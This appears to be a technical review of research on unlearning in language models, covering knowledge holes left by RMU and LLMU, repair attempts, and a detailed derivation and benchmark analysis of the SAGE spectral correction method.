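
Unlearning with RMU did almost no damage to the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model could no longer answer anything about the Challenger shuttle itself. It reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored lower-case "challenger". But rephrased or indirect questions could still draw out every fact RMU was supposed to have removed.

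### Two repairs, and the holes they left

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the LLMU model with the questions they had found. One was to fine-tune the unlearned model on the adjacent and latent questions. They compared ordinary training on the answers with training the model to match the original model's output probabilities. The other was to rerun LLMU from the original model with a new retain set of 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA. They then searched for new holes, added some of them to the retain set and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

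The last three columns of the table give average judge scores. "Newly found" means latent questions from a fresh search on the model in that row.

| Model | Harmful answers to forget prompts (%) | Adjacent | Latent, used in repair | Latent, newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0 | 3.5 | – | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned to match original | 90 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
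| Unlearned again, round 1 | 0 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unlearned again, round 2 | 0 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 |
| Unlearned again, round 3 | 0 | 4.7 | – | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning closed most of the known knowledge holes, but it also brought back harmful answers. Training the model to match the original on harmless questions alone restored harmful answers for 90 per cent of the forget prompts. Those questions could hardly have taught the model the harmful content again, so LLMU must have suppressed much of that content without erasing it.

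Repeating the unlearning kept the harmful answers at zero but repaired less. After round 1, 62 per cent of the 600 latent questions in the retain set still scored below 2. The adjacent score rose, then fell below its unrepaired level, then partly recovered. Some of that swing may be chance, because LLMU's results varied a lot between runs on all weights.

The search found new holes after every repair, a pattern Ko and colleagues call an "onion effect". But the search keeps only questions that have already produced gibberish, so a low score on the new questions is almost guaranteed. The result shows that holes remained, but not whether there were fewer of them. The holes in the model fine-tuned to match the original may have been less stable, since only 15 per cent of its newly found questions scored 1 on the retest. Both repair attempts also used a single unlearning method.

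Stopping earlier would have prevented much of the adjacent damage. Between steps 600 and 740 of the LLMU run, the share of harmful answers to forget prompts fell from 4 per cent to zero, while the adjacent score fell from 7.0 to 3.4. But the search found latent failures at both steps, and even at step 400, when more than half of the answers were still harmful.

### Knowledge holes in models that read images

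In an August 2026 follow-up, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models that take images as well as text. They reused sentence patterns from harmful answers in 800 harmless prompts. One prompt gives "mix" and "pack" steps that echo a harmful recipe, then asks for the remaining steps in making a bath bomb. They did not select prompts because models failed on them, so the results describe this whole class of question. After RMU, the average score for LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, although the model's score on MMVet, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly.

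Their repair, SPAR, works during unlearning and is based on the idea that the strongest directions in a model's activations carry general phrasing. For each forget example, it finds the top two directions in a frozen reference model and filters them out of the activations before computing the forget loss, so the loss acts mainly on what is left. Another loss term trains the model on the same answers with the content words masked and the image blank.

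On LLaVA, no attacks (prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers) succeeded after SPAR, and the answer score stayed at 7.07. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SPAR also preserved good answers, but attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent before unlearning. You et al. suggest that Qwen's shorter activation vectors mix phrasing with content, and that the filter protected the wrong things. With the filter off, attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time. Protecting the strongest directions is therefore safe only if the unwanted knowledge lies mostly outside them.

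### What this means for a repair fitted to a fixed sample

A repair can only address damage that shows up in its sample. In the Challenger experiment, NPO raised the model's accuracy on the nearby retain questions used in training from 28 to 76 per cent, but accuracy on new questions about equally close topics fell from 36 to 21 per cent.

Corrections that use activation geometry have a similar problem. In the retained response, Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖vᵢᵀΔ‖², any direction that the sample never uses has σᵢ = 0 and adds nothing, however large the update is in that direction. Suppose the earlier two-coordinate example gains a third coordinate that the sample never uses, so the sample's inputs are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the update is (1, 3, 4). The retained response is still 109, whatever the third entry of the update. Deleting the first two entries reduces the response to zero. But the output for a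 harmless question with input (0, 0.6, 0.8), which had moved by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0, still moves by 3.2, almost two thirds of the original change. SAGE, the correction by Zhang and colleagues, also depends on a calibration sample and leaves directions outside it unchanged.

The sample need not contain every question, though, as long as it covers the directions those questions use. Peleg and colleagues repeated their experiment with training data that included questions about the shuttle itself, shared words and shared sentence forms. Accuracy on harmless questions outside the training data rose from 24 to 45 per cent for GradDiff, close to the original model's 51. NPO did not benefit (41 against 40 per cent). The forget questions also changed, so the retain data may not account for the whole gain.

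To guide the choice of that coverage, Ko and colleagues call for methods that predict, before unlearning starts, which harmless knowledge is at risk. Su and colleagues try to do this with their predictor.

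## Correcting a finished update with retained activations: how SAGE works

SAGE, short for Spectral Activation-Geometry Sanitization, repairs an unlearned model without repeating the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues released it in June 2026. A developer needs the weights from before and after unlearning, a small sample of retained text and some forget examples. The same correction can be applied after gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or any other unlearning method that changes the weights.

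Zhang and colleagues tracked how far module outputs on retained text moved during unlearning. The outputs moved sharply and the model's retained ability fell substantially, even after forgetting had largely levelled off. Part of the finished update therefore seems to damage retained ability while adding little forgetting, which is a reason to remove it.

### From the source update to the repaired model

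SAGE corrects the matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks, in six steps:

1. Subtract each matrix's weights before unlearning from its weights afterwards. The difference is the source update Δ.
2. Run the calibration sample through the original model and record the module inputs. For each matrix, they form the rows of X.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of X and keep the strongest directions until they hold 90 per cent of the energy (the sum of all σᵢ²).
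4. Filter Δ. Its part along each kept direction vᵢ shrinks to 1/(1 + λσᵢ²) of its size, where λ is a strength that the developer chooses. The rest of Δ stays as it is.
5. Multiply the filtered update by a number α, the same for every matrix, to restore forgetting that the filter has removed.
6. Add the result to the original weights.

SAGE resets all other parameters, such as the word embeddings, to their pre-unlearning values. The default calibration sample has 128 examples, between 3 and 4 per cent of TOFU's retain set.

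To choose α, the developer tries several values on a separate set of forget examples and picks the one that matches the source update's forgetting. This is the only step that uses forget text. A developer who has deleted all the forget set could still compute the filter but would have to guess α.

Zhang and colleagues call the starting point the pretrained model, but for TOFU it must be the model that has already learned the invented authors. SAGE moves the model's behaviour on retained text back towards the starting point, so it could not restore knowledge of these authors from a model that had never seen them.

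Steps 2 and 3 depend only on the original model and the sample, so a developer can reuse their results for several unlearned versions of the same model. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, SAGE took about 9 minutes and 7.9 GiB of GPU memory. The unlearning runs took 22 to 38 minutes and more than 100 GiB.

### Deriving the filter

For each matrix, SAGE looks for the new update T that minimises

‖T − Δ‖² + λ‖XT‖²

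The first term is the squared distance between the new update and the source update. The second is the retained response of the new update, multiplied by λ. A larger λ makes this response smaller but moves the new update further from the source update.

Without the first term, the best choice would be T = 0, which would restore the model's original weights and so remove both the retained response and the forgetting. The first term prevents this, although it contains no forget text. Zhang and colleagues reason that the source method was trained to forget, so its finished update is the best available record of what forgetting requires. The term penalizes changes of the same size equally in every direction, whether or not the forgetting depends on that direction.

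To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

2(T − Δ) + 2λXᵀXT = 0

(I + λXᵀX) T = Δ

T = (I + λXᵀX)⁻¹ Δ

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because for any unit vector u, uᵀ(I + λXᵀX)u = 1 + λ‖Xu‖², which is at least 1. For the same reason, the objective curves upward in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.

The singular value decomposition shows what this solution does to each direction. Since XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ, multiplying XᵀX on the left by vᵢᵀ gives σᵢ²vᵢᵀ. Multiplying the second line above by vᵢᵀ therefore gives

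(1 + λσᵢ²) vᵢᵀT = vᵢᵀΔ

vᵢᵀT = vᵢᵀΔ / (1 + λσᵢ²)

Each direction's shrinkage factor is independent of the others. A direction with no energy keeps all of its part of the update, and one with energy 1/λ keeps half.

This derivation uses all of X, but SAGE replaces X with a version rebuilt from only the kept directions, which is equivalent to setting the other σᵢ to zero. Zhang and colleagues drop the weak directions because a small sample estimates them poorly, and a filter that used them could fit noise in the sample. But knowledge that few retained texts use may lie in these directions, and SAGE then does not correct the update there.

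### The filter on the running example

In the two-coordinate example, the directions have energies of 100 and 1, and the forget token is (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1 and both directions kept, the first entry of the update shrinks by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 and the second by 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1.

The forget response below is the change in the forget token's output. To bring it back to 3.0, α must be 3.0 / 2.24 = 1.34.

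| Stage | Update | Output change for (10, 0) | Output change for (0, 1) | Retained response | Forget response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source update | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 | 109 | 3.0 |
| After the filter | (0.091, 2.727) | 0.91 | 2.73 | 8.3 | 2.24 |
| After rescaling by 1.34 | (0.122, 3.659) | 1.22 | 3.66 | 14.9 | 3.0 |

For the same change to the forget token, the retained response is now about a seventh of what it was. The whole reduction comes from the common token. The output for the rare token (0, 1) moves further than it did under the source update, because α enlarges the second entry by more than the filter reduced it.

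The result is worse still for directions that the sample never uses. The filter leaves the update unchanged in those directions and SAGE then multiplies it by α, so any damage that lies wholly in them grows whenever α is above 1. In the three-coordinate version of the example, the source update (1, 3, 4) moved the output for the harmless question (0, 0.6, 0.8) by 5.0. After filtering and rescaling by 1.34, the update moves it by 6.5.

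The 90 per cent threshold would keep only the first direction here, because it holds 100 of the 101 units of energy. The filtered update would be (0.091, 3). After rescaling by 1.22, the retained response would be 14.7, almost the same as before.

### How close λ = 5 comes to a hard projection

A hard projection removes the whole part of an update that lies in chosen directions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, describes a method that allows changes only in directions whose energy is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues contrast SAGE with such methods because its shrinkage is gradual. But at their default λ of 5, the difference is small for any direction with much energy. The table gives the share of the update that survives.

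| Energy of the direction | Share left, λ = 0.1 (%) | Share left, λ = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9 | 95.2 |
| 1 | 90.9 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The energy σᵢ² can easily be large because it is a sum over tokens. If a sample has 10,000 tokens and their squared component along a direction averages 0.01, the energy of that direction is 100. At λ = 5, SAGE removes 99.8 per cent of the update along that direction. Doubling the sample with similar text doubles every energy, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

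Step 3 has already discarded the weakest directions, so most of the remaining ones probably have energies far above 1/λ = 0.2. In that case, what SAGE removes depends on the energy threshold and very little on the exact value of λ. This would explain why retained scores on TOFU barely changed when Zhang and colleagues varied λ between 1 and 10.

As λ grows very large, the filter approaches a hard projection onto the directions outside the kept ones. If SAGE kept every direction that has any energy, this limit would remove every part of the update that affects the sample. In the running example, with both directions kept, it would remove the whole update.

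### The suppression difference

Shrinking the whole update would also reduce the retained response. A filter is useful only if it reduces the response on retained text more than the response on forget text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues define the suppression for a set of module inputs X as

S = 1 − ‖XT‖² / ‖XΔ‖²

where T is the filtered update before rescaling. They compute it once with retained inputs (S_r) and once with forget inputs (S_f). The suppression difference is Γ = S_r − S_f.

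In the running example with λ = 0.1, S_r = 1 − 8.3/109 = 0.92 and S_f = 1 − (2.24/3.0)² = 0.44, so Γ = 0.48. Halving the whole update would make S_r and S_f both 0.75, so Γ would be zero.

The sign of Γ determines whether the filter still helps after rescaling. Restoring the squared forget response to its original size multiplies all squared responses by 1/(1 − S_f). The retained response then ends up at

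(1 − S_r) / (1 − S_f)

of its original size, which is below 1 exactly when Γ is positive. In the example it is 0.076 / 0.556 = 0.14, and 14 per cent of 109 is the 14.9 in the table.

If the forget token were (1, 0), it would lie entirely along the direction that retained text uses most. The filter would reduce its response from 1 to 0.091, so α would have to be 11. The rescaled update would be (1, 30), and its retained response would be 1,000 instead of 109. Here Γ is 0.92 − 0.99 = −0.07. Zhang and colleagues note that the filter never increases the retained response on the calibration sample, but this guarantee no longer holds when α is above 1.

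Zhang and colleagues measured the suppression in every corrected matrix for two unlearning methods, WGA and SatImp, which also reweights the forget loss. The distribution of Γ was shifted towards positive values in all four runs. The table gives the averages over matrices. Its last column is only a rough estimate because it applies the formula above to those averages.

| Model and method | Mean S_r | Mean S_f | Mean Γ | Retained response after full rescaling (% of original) |
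|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, WGA | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.028 | 32 |
| Llama 1B, SatImp | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.021 | 40 |
| Llama 3B, WGA | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.035 | 24 |
| Llama 3B, SatImp | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.025 | 31 |

A Γ of 0.03 matters here because the filter removes nearly all of both responses, and the effect depends on the ratio of what remains. If S_f were only 0.10, the same Γ would leave 97 per cent of the retained response after rescaling.

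More surprisingly, the S_f column shows that SAGE removes about 96 per cent of the squared response on forget text, even though it is meant to preserve the forgetting. This reduces the typical output change to a fifth of its original size. Restoring it fully would take an α of about 5, but in a test of WGA on the 1-billion-parameter model, an α of 1.5 was enough to match the source update's extraction strength on the forget set. Most of the output change on forget text was apparently not needed to stop the model from reciting it. The forget response is therefore a poor measure of forgetting, and a positive Γ can only partly explain why SAGE works.

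### The same formula in earlier work

The matrix XᵀX had already served a similar purpose in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of a model into one by calculation on their weights. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, introduced a method called RegMean. For each matrix, it finds the merged weights W whose outputs are closest to those of each version on that version's own text. For two versions with weights W₁ and W₂, it minimises

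‖X₁(W − W₁)‖² + ‖X₂(W − W₂)‖²

and the solution, with C₁ = X₁ᵀX₁ and C₂ = X₂ᵀX₂, is

W = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹ (C₁W₁ + C₂W₂)

In each direction, the version whose text has more energy there has more influence on the result.

SAGE's filter is a special case of this formula. Let the two versions be the original model, with weights W₀, and the unlearned model, with weights W₀ + Δ. Give the original model the matrix λXᵀX from retained text, and give the unlearned model the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Then

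W = (λXᵀX + I)⁻¹ (λXᵀX W₀ + W₀ + Δ) = W₀ + (I + λXᵀX)⁻¹ Δ

This is the corrected model before rescaling. In effect, SAGE merges the original model back into the unlearned one, and the original dominates wherever the activations from retained text have high energy.

The connection also points to a weakness in adding a fixed constant to the diagonal of XᵀX. Jin and colleagues warn that the size of XᵀX can differ greatly between models, layers and datasets, so the same constant suits some matrices better than others. When they merged emotion classifiers built on the T5 language model, the average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) ranged from 28.2 to 39.1 depending on the constant, compared with 40.3 when they scaled the regularisation to each matrix.

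In SAGE, the identity matrix is such a constant. The same λ could therefore nearly delete a direction in one module but leave an equally important one in another module almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows a separate λ for each matrix, and they report that values below 5 may work better on MUSE and WMDP. The problem is smaller when λ is large enough to delete nearly every kept direction.

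An even earlier version of the filter comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without losing the old ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, multiplied every training step by a matrix P built from the inputs of earlier tasks. In the notation used here, with a small constant c,

P = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ + cI)⁻¹X = (I + XᵀX/c)⁻¹

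which is SAGE's filter with λ = 1/c. A small c means a large λ, so this filter too is close to a hard projection.

With this filter, a classifier that learned 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters one at a time reached 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.9 per cent for ordinary training in the same order and 97.5 per cent for training on all the characters together. Zeng and colleagues also note that each new task adds input directions to protect, and once these fill the input space, the layer cannot learn anything more. The main difference from SAGE is timing. A network trained under the filter can adapt its later steps to what the filter removed earlier, whereas SAGE filters the update once, after training, and can only rescale what is left.

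### What the filter assumes

SAGE treats each matrix as if its inputs were fixed, but changes in earlier layers shift them. Suppose these changes move a token's input at a later matrix W from x to x + δ. The matrix's output then changes by

(x + δ)(W + Δ) − xW = xΔ + δ(W + Δ)

SAGE measures and shrinks only the first term. If xΔ were exactly zero in every module for some retained text, the second term would vanish too. The first module's outputs would not change, so the next module would receive its original inputs, and so on through the network. In practice, the correction leaves small changes, which later layers can amplify.

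RegMean makes the same assumption, and Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *RegMean++*. The deeper the layer, the less a merged image classifier's representations resembled those of the models it was built from. So they merged the layers in order, computing each layer's inputs from the layers already merged. Average accuracy on eight image tasks rose from 82.4 to 84.4 per cent for one model, and by 1.2 and 0.6 points for two others.

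A developer could adapt SAGE in the same way by correcting one layer, running the sample through it, and correcting the next. The recorded inputs would then depend on the update, so the developer could no longer reuse them for other unlearned versions of the model.

The retained response also includes output changes that do no harm. For this reason, Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Past, Future, All at Once*, object to methods that require XΔ = 0. This condition is enough to protect old knowledge but stricter than necessary. It may also rule out every update except zero, because a large sample can have some energy in every input direction. SAGE avoids this second problem by dropping weak directions and shrinking the update instead of requiring XΔ to be exactly zero.

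Their own method, JANUS, also corrects a finished update, but it was built for fine-tuning that makes a model lose earlier skills. It computes the gradient of the loss on each retained example and removes only the part of the update that would change those losses. The gradients predict changes in loss reliably only when the update is small, so JANUS applies the update in steps, recomputes the gradients and shortens a step if their directions have changed too much. Zheng and colleagues used JANUS to correct a 7-billion-parameter Llama in 30 minutes on one GPU. SAGE needs no gradients, but it can't distinguish harmful output changes from harmless ones.

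The last assumption is that the sample represents everything the developer wants to keep. The number of examples may matter less than how representative they are. When Jin and colleagues merged five emotion classifiers, the average F1 score was 37.4 with 16 examples for each matrix XᵀX, 40.1 with 160 and 40.6 with 1,600, and more examples brought no clear gain. SAGE's default of 128 is close to 160, though merging classifiers is an easier task than protecting everything a language model knows.

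Research on model compression suggests that the choice of examples matters more. Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, also relies on a small calibration sample. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that models calibrated on general web text lost most of their coding ability when 60 per cent of the weights were removed, although an earlier analysis had found the same kind of text competitive for preserving code at moderate levels of pruning. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) also reports that the sample's make-up and how well it matches a domain strongly affect which abilities survive.

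A correction that uses only the update needs no sample. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) introduces one such method, DG-Hard, for ordinary fine-tuning. DG-Hard takes the singular value decomposition of Δ instead of X, keeps the components with large singular values, and deletes the rest as noise left over from training. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. Across 14 fine-tuned models, DG-Hard recovered an average of 81 per cent of the lost performance on damaged benchmarks and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy on the new task.

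This works if the damage comes from the small, noisy components. But in unlearning, the same large component can cause both the forgetting and the damage. The update (1, 3) in the running example has only one component because it has a single output column, so DG-Hard could only keep or delete the whole update. SAGE can split it by using the retained inputs to determine which of its two entries does more harm.

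## What SAGE recovered on three benchmarks, and what its tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE with OpenUnlearning, the shared test software built by Dorna and colleagues. On TOFU, they used six source methods to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the invented authors from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, for a total of 54 runs. They also corrected six methods on each half of MUSE (news and books) with Llama-2-7B, and six on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. The source methods were allowed ten epochs of training, and SAGE used 128 retained examples by default.

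The table gives averages over source methods. A good correction raises the retention score and leaves the forgetting score where it was or lower.

| Benchmark | Retention measure | Before → after SAGE | Forgetting measure | Before → after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Extraction strength | 0.587 → 0.741 | Extraction strength | 0.127 → 0.123 |
| MUSE | ROUGE | 0.371 → 0.518 | Extraction strength | 0.056 → 0.052 |
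| WMDP (cyber) | MMLU accuracy | 0.496 → 0.521 | Accuracy on hazardous questions | 0.318 → 0.323 |

The TOFU models had an average retained extraction strength of 0.871 before unlearning. The source updates lowered it by 0.284, and SAGE restored 0.154 of that, or 54 per cent.

The correction takes little compute, but it runs in addition to the source run, and on the 3-billion-parameter model SAGE adds 24 to 41 per cent to the time unlearning takes. Its low memory use helps only a developer who receives an unlearned model from someone else, because the source run needs far more memory.

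### Where the gains come from

The next table splits the TOFU results by source method, with each figure an average over nine runs.

| Source method | Retained extraction strength | Forget extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.484 → 0.800 | 0.064 → 0.061 |
| NPO | 0.358 → 0.562 | 0.100 → 0.096 |
| RMU | 0.711 → 0.843 | 0.039 → 0.037 |
| WGA | 0.673 → 0.780 | 0.075 → 0.072 |
| SatImp | 0.612 → 0.718 | 0.161 → 0.155 |
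| SimNPO | 0.682 → 0.742 | 0.324 → 0.316 |

Thirteen of the 54 runs account for 62 per cent of the total gain, and the median gain is 0.107. In all 13, the source update had done serious damage. For example, removing 1 per cent of the authors with RMU cut the 1-billion-parameter model's retention to 0.216, and SAGE raised it to 0.691. When RMU removed 10 per cent from the same model, retention was still 0.707, and SAGE added only 0.002. In three other RMU runs, retention fell by at most 0.007 after SAGE was applied.

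SAGE sometimes recovered little even when the damage was serious. After NPO removed 5 per cent of the authors, SAGE raised retention from 0.140 to 0.543 on the 3-billion-parameter model but only from 0.131 to 0.180 on the smallest one. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One example of a recovered answer concerns whether Anara Yusifova, an invented author in the retain set, has any siblings. The unlearned model answered that she has an older sister who is a make-up artist. After the correction, it answered that this information is not publicly available.

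On MUSE, almost all of the improvement comes from the books, where average retained ROUGE rose from 0.311 to 0.580. On the news articles it rose from 0.430 to 0.457. Two unlearning methods had reduced retained ROUGE on the books to nearly zero. SAGE raised it from 0.052 to 0.610 for GradDiff and from 0.042 to 0.605 for PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. These two results make up 63 per cent of the total gain on MUSE. On the news articles, SAGE lowered PDU's retained score from 0.501 to 0.484.

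For WMDP, the original model answered 44.5 per cent of the hazardous questions and 58.5 per cent of MMLU correctly.

| Source method | Hazardous questions (%), before → after SAGE | MMLU (%), before → after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 24.5 → 24.4 | 53.6 → 56.1 |
| SimNPO | 41.8 → 42.6 | 57.2 → 58.7 |
| RMU | 26.1 → 27.9 | 51.1 → 57.0 |
| UNDIAL | 39.0 → 39.7 | 56.5 → 58.4 |
| WGA | 34.8 → 34.8 | 54.6 → 57.0 |
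| PDU | 24.3 → 24.5 | 24.3 → 25.5 |

After PDU, the model scored no better than random guessing among four options, and SAGE could not repair it. For the other five methods, SAGE restored 73 per cent of the lost MMLU accuracy. But hazardous accuracy also rose for four of the six methods, though the rises are small in absolute terms and some may be due to chance. They matter most for SimNPO, which had removed only 2.7 points of hazardous accuracy. SAGE restored 0.8 of those points, leaving a model close to the original on both tests.

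### Privacy leakage and model utility

Average privacy leakage on TOFU fell from 68.3 to 64.1, but UNDIAL accounts for the whole fall. Across the other 45 runs, leakage rose by 0.6 on average. Individual results changed by large amounts in both directions. After RMU had removed 1 per cent of the authors, SAGE raised leakage from 25.0 to 70.9 on the 3-billion-parameter model and lowered it from 55.4 to 3.1 on the largest one.

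Small changes in this leakage score mean little, because Llama models never trained on the authors still scored between 3.4 and 18.6. When SAGE corrected NPO on the smallest model with 10 per cent of the authors removed, leakage rose from 1.99 to 14.05. A model never trained on those authors scores 10.43 on the same test, so it is unclear whether the correction exposed anything.

Zhang and colleagues also report only the absolute value of the score. In MUSE, the sign indicates whether a model unlearned too little or too much, so two models with a reported score of 50 may have opposite faults.

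SAGE raised average model utility from 0.609 to 0.623. On the largest model, however, it lowered utility in all six runs with RMU and UNDIAL. Those source updates had raised utility above its pre-unlearning value of 0.627, and SAGE moved it back towards that value, as one would expect from a filter that undoes improvements as well as damage.

Retained extraction strength can also improve in a model that remains useless. Zhang and colleagues tried SAGE on DPO (direct preference optimisation), which in unlearning usually trains the model to prefer a substitute answer over the forgotten one. After DPO removed 5 per cent of the authors from the smallest model, SAGE raised retained extraction strength from 0.235 to 0.349, but model utility fell from 0.017 to 0.013.

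### The floor of the forgetting measure

The claim that SAGE preserves forgetting rests mainly on forget extraction strength. For several source methods, this score was already too low to show much change. With 10 per cent of the authors removed, RMU and WGA left the smallest model at 0.033, below the 0.055 scored by a model never trained on those authors.

A model can score below one that never learned the answers, because a model without that knowledge can still guess the end of some answers from the words before it. A model that must see 29 tokens of a 30-token answer before it can supply the last one scores 1/30, or 0.033. The same value recurs across methods and model sizes, so it is probably close to the lowest possible score on these questions. A model that scores this low can no longer guess even obvious endings.

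In 22 of the 54 TOFU runs, the source update had pushed extraction strength below that of a model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. These 22 runs account for 56 per cent of SAGE's total gain in retention. In them, the correction could weaken the forgetting somewhat before extraction strength showed it.

The other 32 runs are better evidence for SAGE. Their forget scores started at or above the level of an ignorant model and did not rise in any run, while retention rose by 0.115 on average. SAGE chooses α to match the source update's forgetting, which partly explains the steady forget scores but does not explain the rise in retention.

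Forgetting too much is also a fault in itself, since unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the forget set. Dorna and colleagues recommend stopping once the model has returned to its default behaviour. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tried 32 settings for gradient ascent and NPO, and both methods still made forget text far less probable than the reference model did. At equal forgetting, the output probabilities of these two methods were about twice as far from the reference as those of methods designed to restore the model's earlier predictions.

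### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues varied SAGE's settings one at a time on the smallest model, with 10 per cent of the authors removed. The table shows some of the results for WGA.

| Setting | Retained extraction strength | Forget extraction strength | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA without SAGE | 0.627 | 0.033 | 60.7 |
| SAGE, default settings | 0.734 | 0.033 | 58.8 |
| λ = 0 | 0.629 | 0.033 | 60.7 |
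| λ = 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.033 | 58.9 |
| λ = 10 | 0.736 | 0.033 | 58.8 |
| Directions with 50% of the energy | 0.677 | 0.033 | 59.5 |
| Directions with 95% of the energy | 0.748 | 0.033 | 58.4 |
| All directions | 0.607 | 0.033 | 60.5 |
| 16 calibration examples | 0.713 | 0.033 | 59.4 |
| 256 calibration examples | 0.764 | 0.033 | 58.4 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.046 | 5.2 |
| α = 1.0 | 0.769 | 0.037 | 38.1 |
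| α = 1.5 | 0.746 | 0.033 | 58.1 |
| α = 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.033 | 54.5 |

Setting λ to zero switches the filter off, so SAGE only rescales the update and resets the parameters outside the attention and feed-forward matrices. The resulting score of 0.629 is almost the same as without SAGE, so nearly all the gain in this run comes from the filter.

The filter's exact strength matters much less. With λ at 0.01 instead of the default 5, SAGE still achieves 89 per cent of the gain. This weaker filter keeps half of the update along a direction with an energy of 100, and 1 per cent along one with an energy of 10,000. Most of the repairable damage therefore seems to lie in directions with very high energy, where the default λ removes almost all of the update. A hard projection that removes those directions might do just as well, but the ablations do not include one.

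The number of directions matters more. Correcting all of them gave 0.607, worse than no correction. The filter can then delete nearly the whole update, and what remains needs a large α to produce any forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues describe SAGE as relatively insensitive to the size of the calibration sample. Sixteen examples give 80 per cent of the gain from the default 128, but the score was still rising at 256, so the default is a compromise.

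The same ablations with RMU are a weak test of the filter, because RMU had left retention at 0.707 and there was little to repair. A poor setting can still cause harm, as correcting only the directions with half of the energy reduced retention to 0.679.

The results for α are the most useful to a developer. At α = 0.8, WGA with SAGE had higher retention, much lower leakage and slightly higher utility than at the default. Its forget score of 0.046 was still below the 0.055 of a model never trained on the authors. SAGE's usual rule sets α to match the forgetting of the source update, including any excess, so it gave a different value. If a developer can estimate the forget score of a model without the forgotten knowledge, that score would be a better target for α.

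Retention of 0.781 is also higher than the model's 0.736 before unlearning. WGA's source run may have kept training on retained answers, in which case the score includes some extra memorisation as well as knowledge that SAGE preserved. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found a similar effect when gradient ascent and NPO included a retain term. The loss on retained text fell to nearly zero, far below the reference model's.

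### How much would a weaker update achieve?

A developer could also reduce the damage without any activation statistics, by multiplying the source update by a number below 1. In the running example, the source update (1, 3) changes the forget token's output by 3.0 and has a retained response of 109. Suppose a change of 1.5 is enough to stop the model from reciting the forgotten text. Halving the update then cuts the retained response to 27 with no visible loss of forgetting. Filtering the update with λ = 0.1 and scaling it to the same change of 1.5 cuts the response to 3.7. The filter is better here, but halving alone achieves more than three quarters of the reduction from 109 to 3.7.

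Separating the two effects requires weakening the source update until it forgets only as much as the SAGE version, then comparing retention. Zhang and colleagues do not report this control. The λ = 0 result comes closest, but it holds the forget score at the floor of 0.033, so it can't show what plain weakening would gain if the score could rise to 0.046, as it did for SAGE with α at 0.8.

Work on comparing unlearning methods shows that plain weakening can achieve a lot. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mixed the weights from before and after unlearning. With a mixing factor a between 0 and 1, the result is

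(1 − a)W + a(W + Δ) = W + aΔ

which is the original model plus a weakened update. They looked for the largest a that kept about 90 per cent of the original retained score on Llama-2-7B, so that they could compare methods by forgetting alone. As a increased, both scores changed smoothly, which makes the search easy.

The table shows the TOFU results. Before unlearning, the retained extraction strength was 0.828 and the forget score was between 0.77 and 0.83. The KL penalty discourages changes to the output probabilities on retained text.

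| Source method | Authors removed | Retained, before → after mixing | Forget, before → after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.000 → 0.754 | 0.000 → 0.133 |
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 0.000 → 0.778 | 0.000 → 0.703 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 5% | 0.199 → 0.721 | 0.000 → 0.095 |
| NPO | 5% | 0.499 → 0.721 | 0.089 → 0.110 |
| NPO | 10% | 0.694 → 0.777 | 0.162 → 0.370 |

In some runs, weakening recovered most of the lost retention while undoing little of the unlearning. With NPO and 5 per cent of the authors removed, retention rose by 0.222 and the forget score by only 0.021. In other runs, such as gradient ascent at 5 per cent, weakening undid the unlearning. SAGE improved retention on TOFU without raising the forget score, which plain weakening did not do in any row of this table. But the two teams used different models and training settings, so we can't tell from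 these results how much of SAGE's gain depends on the filter. *GRU* (2025), which introduces a method for adjusting each unlearning step, has since used the same mixing to compare methods at 85, 90 and 95 per cent retention.

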